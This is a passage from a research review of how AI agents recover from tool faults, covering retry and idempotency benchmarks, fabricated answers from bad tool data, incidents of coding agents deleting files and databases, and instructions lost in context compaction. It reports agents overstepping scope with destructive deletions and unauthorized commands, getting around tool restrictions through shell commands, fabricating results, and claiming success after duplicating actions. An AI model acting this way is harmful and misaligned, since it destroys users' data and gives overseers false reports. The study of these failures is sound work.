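*UndoBench*, from October 2026, has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging. Its developers kept 12 for the final test and ran each one in pairs of runs that shared a starting state and a random seed. One run in each pair was normal, and in the other a change took effect but its confirmation was lost. The test covered two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B), two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 seeds, for a total of 2,880 pairs.

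For pair *i*, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the normal run succeeded and 0 if it did not, and let *F*ᵢ be the same for the faulted run. The benchmark's main measure, the conditional recovery success rate, is

(sum of *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ) / (sum of *C*ᵢ).

This is the share of faulted runs that succeeded, counting only tasks the agent could do without faults. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal with no duplicate or missing effects.

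The normal run succeeded in 2,406 of the 2,880 pairs (83.5 percent), and the faulted run also succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406 (46.7 percent). Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would have given 39.0 percent, but it would have counted tasks the agent couldn't do even without the fault as failures to recover.

| Recovery method | Recovered | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
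| Repeat the call with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local journal of changes, then repeat the call | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The journal hardly helped because it recorded only what the agent had sent, and the missing information was on the server. Keys had a limited effect because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that honored them. In one of those three, the subscription renewal, recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent.

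The average combines workflows with very different results. With simple retries, the agents always recovered in three workflows, never recovered in five, and had mixed results in three. Neither model could complete the twelfth even without a fault. Retrying the creation of a Git release tag was safe because Git rejects a second tag with the same name, but retrying an urgent pager message sent it again. A benchmark with more release tags and fewer pager messages would have reported a much higher recovery rate for the same models.

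The developers then tested two commercial models on the same 12 workflows. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1 percent of the tasks it could otherwise do and produced duplicate effects in 65.6 percent of all trials. GLM-5.2 recovered in 21.9 percent and duplicated effects in 51.3 percent. Both recovered about half as often as the much smaller Llama models, so the recovery rate doesn't seem to track general ability.

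### Before, during or after the change

Four of the workflows have several steps, so a fault can interrupt them partway through. The developers used these four to compare faults at three points, again with the two commercial models.

| Recovery method | Recovered, fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
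| Repeat with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then repeat if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Repeating a tool call is safe if the fault occurs before the call changes anything, so the choice of method makes no difference in that case. If the fault occurs after the change, repeating the call could make the change twice, and checking first whether it was made prevents this.

A fault during the change leaves the work half done, and repeating the call never repaired it. Checking worked in only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment that starts a new version of a service and then moves traffic to it. The check found the new version already running, so the agent skipped that step and moved the traffic. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further command. In the storage workflow, the check couldn't see the half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded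 the file again. To recover, an agent needs a way to see the partial state and permission to repair it. The problem resembles the HBase bug from the field studies of ordinary software, in which a retry failed because nobody had removed the first attempt's files.

In another experiment, the developers added deduplication to the servers behind all 12 workflows, so that every service recognized repeated requests. The commercial models' recovery rate after lost confirmations rose to 97.2 percent, from 33.2 percent when they used keys that most services ignored. None of the 960 trials produced duplicates. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool, because the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response. The other four came from malformed output later in the task.

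### How much of the failure is the model's

Twelve workflows are a small sample, and running each one with 20 seeds doesn't add more workflows. The 95 percent interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash's recovery rate runs from 2.7 to 43.9 percent, and GLM-5.2's runs from 0 to 50 percent. Among the Llama models, keys beat simple retries by 10.7 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to 24 points.

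The result for checking also needs caution because, in seven of the workflows, the check could not determine whether the change had happened, so the software did not retry. Not retrying counted as a recovery because the change had always happened in the tests of lost confirmations.

A bigger problem for interpretation is that the harness, not the model, controlled retries, automatically repeating a failed call up to three times. If a retry charged a customer twice, the model couldn't be blamed for the second charge, because it didn't choose to retry.

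Mansoor and colleagues set up their comparison similarly. They ran one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. They told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. At the highest fault level, it produced duplicates in 72 percent of runs on one task and 76 percent on the other, compared with 20 percent on both with the wrapper. The experiment therefore measures the damage from a bad policy and the benefit of a better one, but doesn't show how the model would have behaved without those instructions.

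A smaller test by the same team measured the effects of checking and retrying separately. An agent that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent for one that checked and then retried if necessary, and 42 percent for one that retried without checking. The agent that never retried also completed slightly more tasks than the one that checked before retrying, 80 percent compared with 72 percent. Retrying fixes some real failures, but each retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

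### What the strongest models do when they can choose

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents worked with simulated services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, databases and software deployment. After an error, they decided for themselves whether to look up what had happened, wait, retry, ask a human operator or report that they were unsure. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so an agent that charged a card twice and then refunded one payment still counted as having duplicated the charge.

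The table gives the share of runs in which the agent duplicated an action. The first column combines lost confirmations, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, all of which an immediate check can resolve.

| Model | Faults that a check can resolve | Request arrives late | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
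| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

When a confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. They nearly always checked what had happened before trying again. When the request had never arrived, the agents finished 99 percent of the tasks, so they were not avoiding duplicates simply by failing to retry.

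Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both studies tested, duplicated effects in 65.6 percent of trials in *UndoBench*, where the harness retried for it, and in 14 percent in Li's first group of faults, where it could check first. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Li also tested a harness that silently retried every failed call. Across all faults, the duplicate rate rose from 20 percent for GPT-6 Sol, 23 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 26 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 49 percent for all three, so how careful the model was made little difference.

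These low rates depend partly on the instructions. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which real users seldom spell out. Without that sentence, the rate of duplicate actions after faults that a check can resolve rose from 29 to 51 percent for the weaker models and from 4 to 7 percent for the stronger ones.

The agents also did not appear to take more care when a mistake would be permanent. In ambiguous cases, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for reversible actions. This difference could easily be due to chance.

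### Requests that arrive late

In the table's second column, checking isn't enough. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and posted it again. The first request had only been delayed, and its post also appeared, 90 seconds after the agent had sent that request. The agent reported the task as completed. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra looked for the post and did not find it, but asked the human operator instead of posting again, and the announcement went out once.

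Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can guarantee that an action happens exactly once. Suppose the first request is lost for good in one case and arrives very late in another. Until the late request arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that is certain to finish the job in the first case must eventually send the request again. If the original request in the second case is delayed beyond that point, the agent resends it there too, and the action happens twice.

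An agent still has two options that are consistent with the proof. It can ask someone who knows instead of acting on its own, as GPT-6 Astra did. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, it can also wait. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99 percent of runs right, but one that waited one minute got 43 percent right. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in 84 percent of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes of simulated time.

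A misleading check can lead agents to duplicate more actions than they would with no check. When an action left no record that the agents could look up, the stronger models asked the operator in 87 percent of cases and duplicated the action in 13 percent. When they could look up a record, they relied on the result and duplicated about 30 percent of the actions that had no other protection.

A safeguard can do harm in the same way. Li tested a software layer that came with an assurance that it would check before any identical retry. Given this assurance, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3 percent of late-arrival cases instead of 12 percent. Its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent because the software's check couldn't detect a delayed request either.

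### How well agents use idempotency keys

Keys address the late-arrival problem because the service ignores whichever copy comes second. They also address the double deliveries in the table's last column, which produce no error that even the best model could notice. When Li let every service accept keys, the agents attached them in 98 percent of faulted runs without being told to. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. It fell from 61 to 9 percent for late arrivals and from 74 to 7 percent for double deliveries.

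The remaining duplicates caused by late requests came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old key. When an agent reused the original key, no late request caused a duplicate.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how easily a weaker model can make this mistake. Each model received a valid key and an extra key that it should not use. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was described as "Alternative key string". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. A harness can avoid the problem by attaching the key for the model and keeping it the same across retries.

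### Tools that return wrong data

A fault can also do harm when the agent is only reading. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and then caused nine kinds of fault. Across 2,100 faulted runs, the agents answered correctly 19 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 6 to 26 percent of the time. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported $32,000 as "total revenue across all rows". The true figure was $48,750.

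The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents invented answers in 38 percent of runs when the data was incomplete but plausible, and in 15 percent when the system denied access to a file. In 78 percent of the denied-access runs, the agent said it had no answer. To rule out other differences between these faults, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents then gave false answers in 35 percent of runs when the tool returned partial data, 20 percent when it returned an empty result and 16 percent when it returned an explicit refusal.

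When faults were lasting, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers less often (7 percent of runs) than those that repeated it once or not at all (21 percent). False answers usually began when the agent accepted bad data without noticing, so it never entered the retry mode.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) directly measured whether agents notice tool faults, in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 percent where it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked correctly, so some of that 58.8 percent was probably not a response to the fault. A language model judged from the agent's text whether it had noticed, so an agent that noticed but said nothing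 was counted as having missed the fault.

A simple instruction did not solve this in either study. Agents asked to check every tool result detected only about 60 percent of wrong values. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent values, which lowered the overall rate of false answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent but did not lower the rate for partial data. A second model that supervised the agent, together with code that compared the agent's answer with the tools' output, lowered the overall rate to 10.8 percent. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38 to 32 percent, because an answer calculated from half the rows matches the output the agent received.

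The findings on whether reasoning helps seem to conflict. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave more false answers (25.6 percent) when they had to act without writing out their reasoning first. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems less often, by 9 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10 points, and recovered about equally well. The results may differ because the comparisons did. Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning before each action, whereas Kraishan's ordinary models lacked only an extra thinking phase and could still comment between tool calls. Both studies used older or smaller models than the strongest ones in Li's study, so it is unclear how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would spot a truncated table.

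Kraishan also found that two normal runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Compared with that baseline, only one of the four faults, the loss of a tool, clearly changed the final state, with 39.9 percent agreement. In any experiment of this kind, a researcher who compared each faulted run with a single normal one might blame the fault for ordinary variation.

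*UndoBench* uses single pairs of runs, but its results limit how much chance variation could matter. With deduplication on every server, the faulted runs matched the successful normal runs 97.2 percent of the time, so chance can explain only a few percentage points of the much larger gap that *UndoBench* reports.

Some recoveries may be undesirable. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction for tasks with a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 10 to 82 percent. They count this as recovery, which is fair in a test where the lock is an artificial fault, but in an office somebody may have locked the file on purpose.

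### Where the error message appears

An agent's next step can also depend on how the harness presents an error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They left the error in the tool's reply, where harnesses normally put it, or repeated it in a separate note, with or without a sentence of advice. They also varied whether the failed call stayed in the conversation.

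When a tool's reply contained a temporary error, the right response was to repeat the call, but five of the first six models tested did so in at most 37 percent of cases. When the researchers moved the same error into a note, those five almost always responded correctly.

The note could also do harm. When an error was impossible to fix, Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped in 95 percent of cases. It stopped in only 2 percent when the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and added the note to the user's earlier message. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

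The team then built this last arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The change made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. In a small test with a coding agent that could not access some data, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the change, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

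The advice tells the model what to do, so these results measure how well models follow it, not how well they diagnose an error. The advice can also be dangerous when repeating a call has side effects. For temporary errors, the note says that retrying "is expected to succeed". That is good advice for reading a web page, but retrying after a payment timeout could cause a second charge. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

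Li found that the choice of harness barely affected the rate of duplicates, which was between 26 and 30 percent for three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) and a minimal one. But that study used stronger models and gave all four harnesses the same tools and opening instructions, which removed some of the differences that affected the open models.

Fault injection can also miss the danger of repeating a call that has already taken effect. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) randomly rejected 10 or 30 percent of an agent's tool calls while it filled gaps in a schedule, and the agent's scores fell. But a rejected call had no effect, so repeating it was always safe. An agent that retried every failed call without checking would have done well on this test, but in real use it could charge a customer twice if the first payment had gone through despite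 an error.

### How often deployed agents meet these faults

Injected faults can show how easily an agent fails when it has to retry. The results give some support to claim 2, that low-salience modes are more likely to fail per use. Agents in *UndoBench* failed more than half of the faulted runs of tasks they could otherwise complete, and Li's agents never duplicated an action when nothing went wrong. But the failure rate ranges from almost zero to 100 percent depending on the fault, the service and who decides to retry, so retrying has no single failure rate to compare with that of the main task.

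The experiments can't show how often deployed agents meet these faults, because the researchers chose the frequency themselves. Suppose a company's agents make a million payments, of which 100 lose their confirmation and 10 arrive late (these frequencies are invented). A harness that retries blindly and duplicates 65.6 percent of the payments with lost confirmations would cause about 66 double charges. A strong model that checks first, with Li's rate of 0.5 percent, would cause about one double charge from lost confirmations for every two million payments. Late arrivals would cause five or six per million, at the 56 percent rate that Li measured for the strongest models, so the rarer fault would cause most of that model's double charges. If both faults were ten times as common, there would be ten times as many double charges, but the experimental results would be the same.

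A company could measure the real frequencies by counting timeouts on actions that change something and comparing its agents' requests with the records of the services that received them. The agents' own reports would not be enough, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

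## Incidents and tests of cleaning up, waiting and context compaction

Careless cleanup can delete things that nobody meant to lose. In 2026 several people reported that coding agents had deleted far more than the leftovers from their own work. Most of the evidence comes from accounts that users posted online and journalists then reported.

### Two cleanups that deleted the wrong files

In early August 2026 a developer described one such loss on a Reddit forum for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes the post, and Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!*, describes the screenshots. Together they give this sequence:

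1. The developer asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup.
2. The agent put the backup in the wrong directory.
3. It set out to remove the misplaced backup, a step the developer had not requested.
4. It ran "rm -rf", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, on the developer's profile folder.
5. It replied, "Sorry, typo."

A Windows profile folder holds a person's documents, pictures, downloads and many program settings. Rocky points out that the command named only this folder, so Windows itself remained intact, although the developer wrote that the whole drive was gone.

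Both articles attribute the mistake to a confusion over paths. The agent was working on Windows in a Unix-style shell, which writes "C:\Users" as "/c/Users", and it may have mistaken the unfamiliar form for a temporary folder. The journalists inferred this, and the developer's short post doesn't explain the mistake.

The second case, from September, has a much fuller account. A developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The Reddit post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, but a Russian article by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, preserves most of the details:

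1. The developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror, which is a second copy of the project.
2. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.
3. The old copy contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads somewhere else on the disk.
4. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.
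5. The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live.
6. The agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. By then the script had finished.

The agent should therefore have kept about 87 percent of the deleted files. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, which might have helped restore the files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

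SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent was repairing software for analyzing stock-options data and had completed most of its other jobs. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the developer had told the agent to change only the copy.

The script started in the right folder. A safeguard that only compared path names might have allowed every deletion, because a file reached through a junction still appears to be inside the mirror. A safe script would delete the junction itself without entering it. This was an edge case within an easily overlooked mode, since a test on a folder with no junctions would have missed the fault.

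### What the agents were doing when the damage began

As an operating mode, cleanup means removing things the agent made or no longer needs while it does another job. A deletion the user asks for is the main task, so it doesn't count as cleanup. The table applies this rule to the two cases above and four others that drew wide attention.

| Date | What was lost | What the agent was doing | Cleanup? |
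|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A live database, deleted by Replit's agent | Running unauthorized commands during a code freeze | No |
| April 2026 | The database of PocketOS, a software company | Trying to fix a credential mismatch | No |
| August 2026 | A developer's profile folder | Removing a misplaced backup | Yes |
| August 2026 | A developer's 700 GB home directory | Testing a deletion script, or removing the test's leftovers | Doubtful |
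| September 2026 | 48,218 project files | Deleting an old copy before making a new one | Yes |
| November 2026 | A law professor's syllabus and a year of notes | Renumbering pages | No, as far as is known |

Two of the six are clearly cleanup and one is doubtful. The two clear cases first drew attention to cleanup, so the other four are a fairer check, and none of those four is clearly cleanup.

In the doubtful case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of finding junk from AI agents in a temporary directory. He asked Claude Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete the folder afterwards. The model started reviewing its script, and Anthropic's safety system then switched the job to Opus 5 and later to the older Opus 4.8.

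The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 then tested whether the script would refuse to delete important directories, and that the script correctly refused to delete the home directory. According to the article, the test's cleanup code was then supposed to remove its own temporary files, but it reused a variable that still held the path of the home directory and deleted that directory instead.

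Guillemot explained the loss differently in their own post, which Campbell (2026) shared, writing that Claude tested a sandbox by running the delete command on the home directory and the sandbox didn't work. The two explanations call for different fixes, since a better sandbox would not stop a cleanup step that runs outside it.

The PocketOS agent, a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found mismatched credentials. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes the agent's later statement that it had deleted the database volume to "fix" the mismatch. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, though the company recovered its data two days later. An analyst could call this error recovery, which is also a low-salience mode, but it was not cleanup.

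The Replit case can also be read as a failure of waiting. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) mention in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* that the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent's job at that point was arguably to leave everything alone.

Law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find newer files missing. Dropbox had kept earlier versions, so he got everything back. Cross notes that the exact point of failure is unknown, and it could in principle have been a cleanup step after the renumbering.

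Less prominent reports describe other deletions that went wrong, but in some of them the user had asked for the deletion. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* dates one case to December 2025, when a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces the command that Claude Code ran, which listed three project folders and then "~/", the Unix shorthand for the user's home directory.

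Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that was supposed to clear temporary Python folders but erased a drive because of a misplaced backslash. Both incidents are failures of the main task by the rule above, although agents use the same dangerous operation when they clean up after themselves.

In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool, reported a clearer case of unassigned deletion, in which the agent tried to remove one conflicting folder and deleted the whole web application. OpenAI's Codex deletions in July 2026 also involved the agent's own temporary directory, but it isn't clear whether the agent was setting up that directory or removing it.

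### How far to trust the reports

Nobody has independently confirmed the loss of the 48,218 files. The developer's own screenshots show that the claim about the "entire drive" in the August case was wrong. People who have just lost their work may not have the logs to reconstruct it, especially if the agent deleted the logs too.

Several accounts also rely on the agent's explanation of its own mistake. A language model asked why it deleted a database will give a plausible answer whether or not that answer is correct. The PocketOS statement is good evidence that the model could recognize the rule it had broken when asked, but weaker evidence of what led to the deletion.

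Press reports add further errors. Mallett says Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. Repeated coverage can also make one incident look like several. SC Media UK based its report on TechRadar's, which was based on the Reddit post, so the three count as one source for most of what happened.

Like other lists of failures, these reports overrepresent dramatic losses and leave out cleanups that went well, so they can't show that low-salience modes are more likely to fail per use (claim 2).

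The failure rate is hard to guess even roughly without knowing how many cleanups agents perform. Suppose agents performed a billion cleanups in a year and 100 disasters became public. If those were all the disasters, the rate would be one in 10 million. If only one in 100 disasters became public, the rate would be one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

### Larger collections of incidents

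Three research teams have gathered incidents more systematically, which solves some of these problems.

| Collection | Where the incidents come from | Size | Relevant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | GitHub issues for 13 model repositories | 547 confirmed failures | Data loss in 170; bug fixing and setup account for over 65% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GitHub, social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database | 290 reports | Overwriting or other writes 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
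| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | A catalog of agent incidents, attacks and vendor evaluations | 199 incidents | Data loss in 32 of the 72 that caused harm in real use |

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers then removed feature requests, setup errors and ordinary bugs. In trials before the main round of coding, two more annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first. The team rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical severity.

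They sorted the failures by the task the developer had set, so their finding about bug fixing and setup doesn't necessarily count against the importance of cleanup. If an agent fixed a bug and then deleted the wrong folder while tidying up, the incident would count under bug fixing. Developers may also use agents mostly for those two jobs, which would make a share of 65 percent unsurprising. The team recorded the expected and actual behavior for every incident, so another researcher could recode the data by operating mode.

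*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers only misuse of files. Its percentages by type of operation come from 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks. Overwriting files, such as replacing source files with unfinished stubs, is slightly more common than deleting them. Much of the overwriting probably happens during ordinary editing, which is evidence against treating cleanup as the main source of damage.

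The causes the team identified are closer to operating modes. In 50 of the 290 reports, the model pursued roughly the right task but went beyond its scope. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory instead, because it had not marked the character as part of a file name.

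Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 percent involved permanent loss. The agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the cases where its reaction is known. If these public reports are typical, a company that relied on its agents to report bad cleanups would hear about fewer than half of them.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) counts attacks separately from incidents that no attacker caused. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 by the end of October 2026, while attacks rose from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more dangerous, but many more people were also using them, and users may have become more willing to report failures.

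These collections also don't record how much each product was used, so their counts can't show which product is more dangerous. Claude Code appears in 97 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports and Codex in 61, but Claude Code may have had more users. Also, 205 of the reports come from GitHub, where some products have busier public issue trackers than others.

### Tests of the state an agent leaves behind

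A controlled test can count the runs that end well. The closest match to everyday cleanup is *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether coding agents stay within their tasks by looking at changes to code, files and the wider system that a test of the finished job would not detect.

| Kind of task | Unwanted result | Highest rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Unrequested draft or test files | 10.33% |
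| File management | Changes to unrelated files | 21.50% |
| System | Unrequested test and draft scripts | 79% |
| System | Changes to the environment, such as installing software | 53% |

These are the worst results in each category, so a typical agent does better. They also differ greatly in seriousness. Some developers would welcome an extra test script, and most could delete it in seconds, but a change to an unrelated file may go unnoticed for weeks. Still, the 79 percent figure shows that at least one agent can leave something behind more often than not.

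Leftovers can also build up outside the agent's working folder. *Cleaning Up After Claude Worktrees* (Owain.Codes, 2026) describes a setup that made a new copy of a website's database for every worktree, a separate working copy of a project. A command was supposed to remove the database when Claude Code removed the worktree. But archiving a chat didn't trigger the command, so the databases stayed on the server after the work was finished.

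A second cleanup routine ran at the start of each session, but it searched only for databases whose names began with the main database's current name. After the developer renamed the main database, the routine missed every older copy. The corrected version checks which worktrees still exist, labels the databases it owns and can do a dry run, which lists what it would delete without deleting it.

Those precautions also address the opposite danger. Labeling the agent's own files could have protected the profile folder in August, since the folder would have had no label. A dry run in September could have exposed the problem by listing tens of thousands of unexpected files, if somebody had read the list.

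A test of cleanup has to penalize both leftovers and lost files. Otherwise, the best strategy would be to delete anything that looked unnecessary if only leftovers counted, or an agent could get a perfect score by never deleting anything if only lost files counted. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* measures unwanted files and unwanted changes separately, which makes the trade-off visible.

Zhong and colleagues tested a different remedy, a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent which files each command affected and lets it return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99 percent of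 the time both with and without YoloFS.

The agent and the file system together produced the 8 successes, and most people run their agents on an ordinary disk. Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. The approach does avoid a weakness of command filters, the more common safeguard, which look for forbidden words such as "rm" although agents can delete files in many other ways. In 77 of the 290 reports, a shell command got around a restriction on the agent's built-in tools. The agent in the September case used its own script, which a filter on "rm" could easily have missed.

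### RepoClean and cleanup as an assigned task

*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can remove obsolete code from a software project. This differs from an agent cleaning up after its own work, because the agent didn't create the obsolete code and removing it is the whole assignment.

The researchers built 200 tasks from 34 open-source Python projects. They took code that the projects' developers had deleted, put it back into the current version, and kept the cases where this broke at least one test file that had previously passed. The agent has an hour to find and remove the old code, which averages 257 lines across about 16 files. It cannot see the final tests, and the researchers removed the project's history and reset the file dates so that neither would reveal the restored code.

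A task counts as resolved if every test file passes afterwards. The researchers also calculate deletion coverage for each task:

coverage = (lines that the agent deleted and should have deleted) / (all lines that it should have deleted)

GPT-6 Astra did best among seven models, resolving 23 percent of the tasks with an average coverage of 76.2 percent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resolved 21.5 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 13.5 percent. Coverage alone would be a poor measure, because an agent that deleted the entire project would score 100 percent. The tests can catch such excessive deletion, but only in functions they exercise.

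Agents also broke things that had been working. In 113 of the tasks, at least some test files passed at the start, and the seven models made 791 runs on these tasks. In 115 of those runs (about 15 percent), the agent's changes made a passing file fail. In 72 of the 115, the agent had also repaired something, so a partial success could hide new damage.

In one run, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the project still needed, then wrote and passed its own test that the function was gone. When an agent checks its cleanup against its own list of things to delete, it can miss mistakes in that list.

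One experiment comes closer to the low-salience mode. On 40 of the tasks, the researchers replaced the instruction to clean up with a general request to repair the software. The leftover code was still causing the problem, but the agent had to decide for itself whether to remove it.

| Model | Coverage when asked to clean up | Coverage when asked to repair | Resolved when asked to clean up | Resolved when asked to repair |
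|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 10% | 5% |

All three models removed much less old code when nobody mentioned cleanup. GPT-6.1 Sol resolved the same share of tasks either way, so a benchmark that reported only resolved tasks would have shown no difference for that model. With 40 tasks, a 5-percentage-point change in that share is only two tasks, but the drop in coverage is large and consistent.

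This is evidence that agents tend to leave things behind unless asked not to. In the deletion incidents, agents made the opposite error and deleted things they should have kept. RepoClean can't estimate how often that happens, because its agents work in isolated containers where the home directory holds nothing of value.

### Instructions lost in context compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described asking OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to go through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without confirming. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists what appears to be the same case and puts the loss at more than 200 emails.

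The agent had followed the same routine safely on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context. The harness then replaced the conversation with a summary that left out the instruction to wait for approval, and the agent carried on with the rest of the job. Checking the test results more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because a few dozen emails would never have triggered compaction.

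Although emails were removed from the inbox, this was not cleanup in the sense used above, because sorting the inbox was the assigned task. A fault during compaction led to the damage in the main task. Classifying the incident only by its last step would miss the mode that caused it.

Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model did not follow a user's instruction, and in 28 of them compaction had removed the instruction from the context. That is about 10 percent of all their reports. They argue that a better model alone cannot solve the problem, since no model can follow an instruction it no longer has. But a model also writes the compaction summary, so a better model might keep the instruction in it.

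Even a small chance that a compaction drops an instruction becomes a large risk over a long run. If each compaction keeps an instruction with probability *q*, and a lost instruction never returns, the chance that it survives *k* compactions is *q*ᵏ. The OpenAI models that Salle and colleagues tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. With a hypothetical *q* of 99 percent, an instruction from the start of the run would survive 15 compactions 86 percent of the time and 28 compactions about 75 percent of the time.

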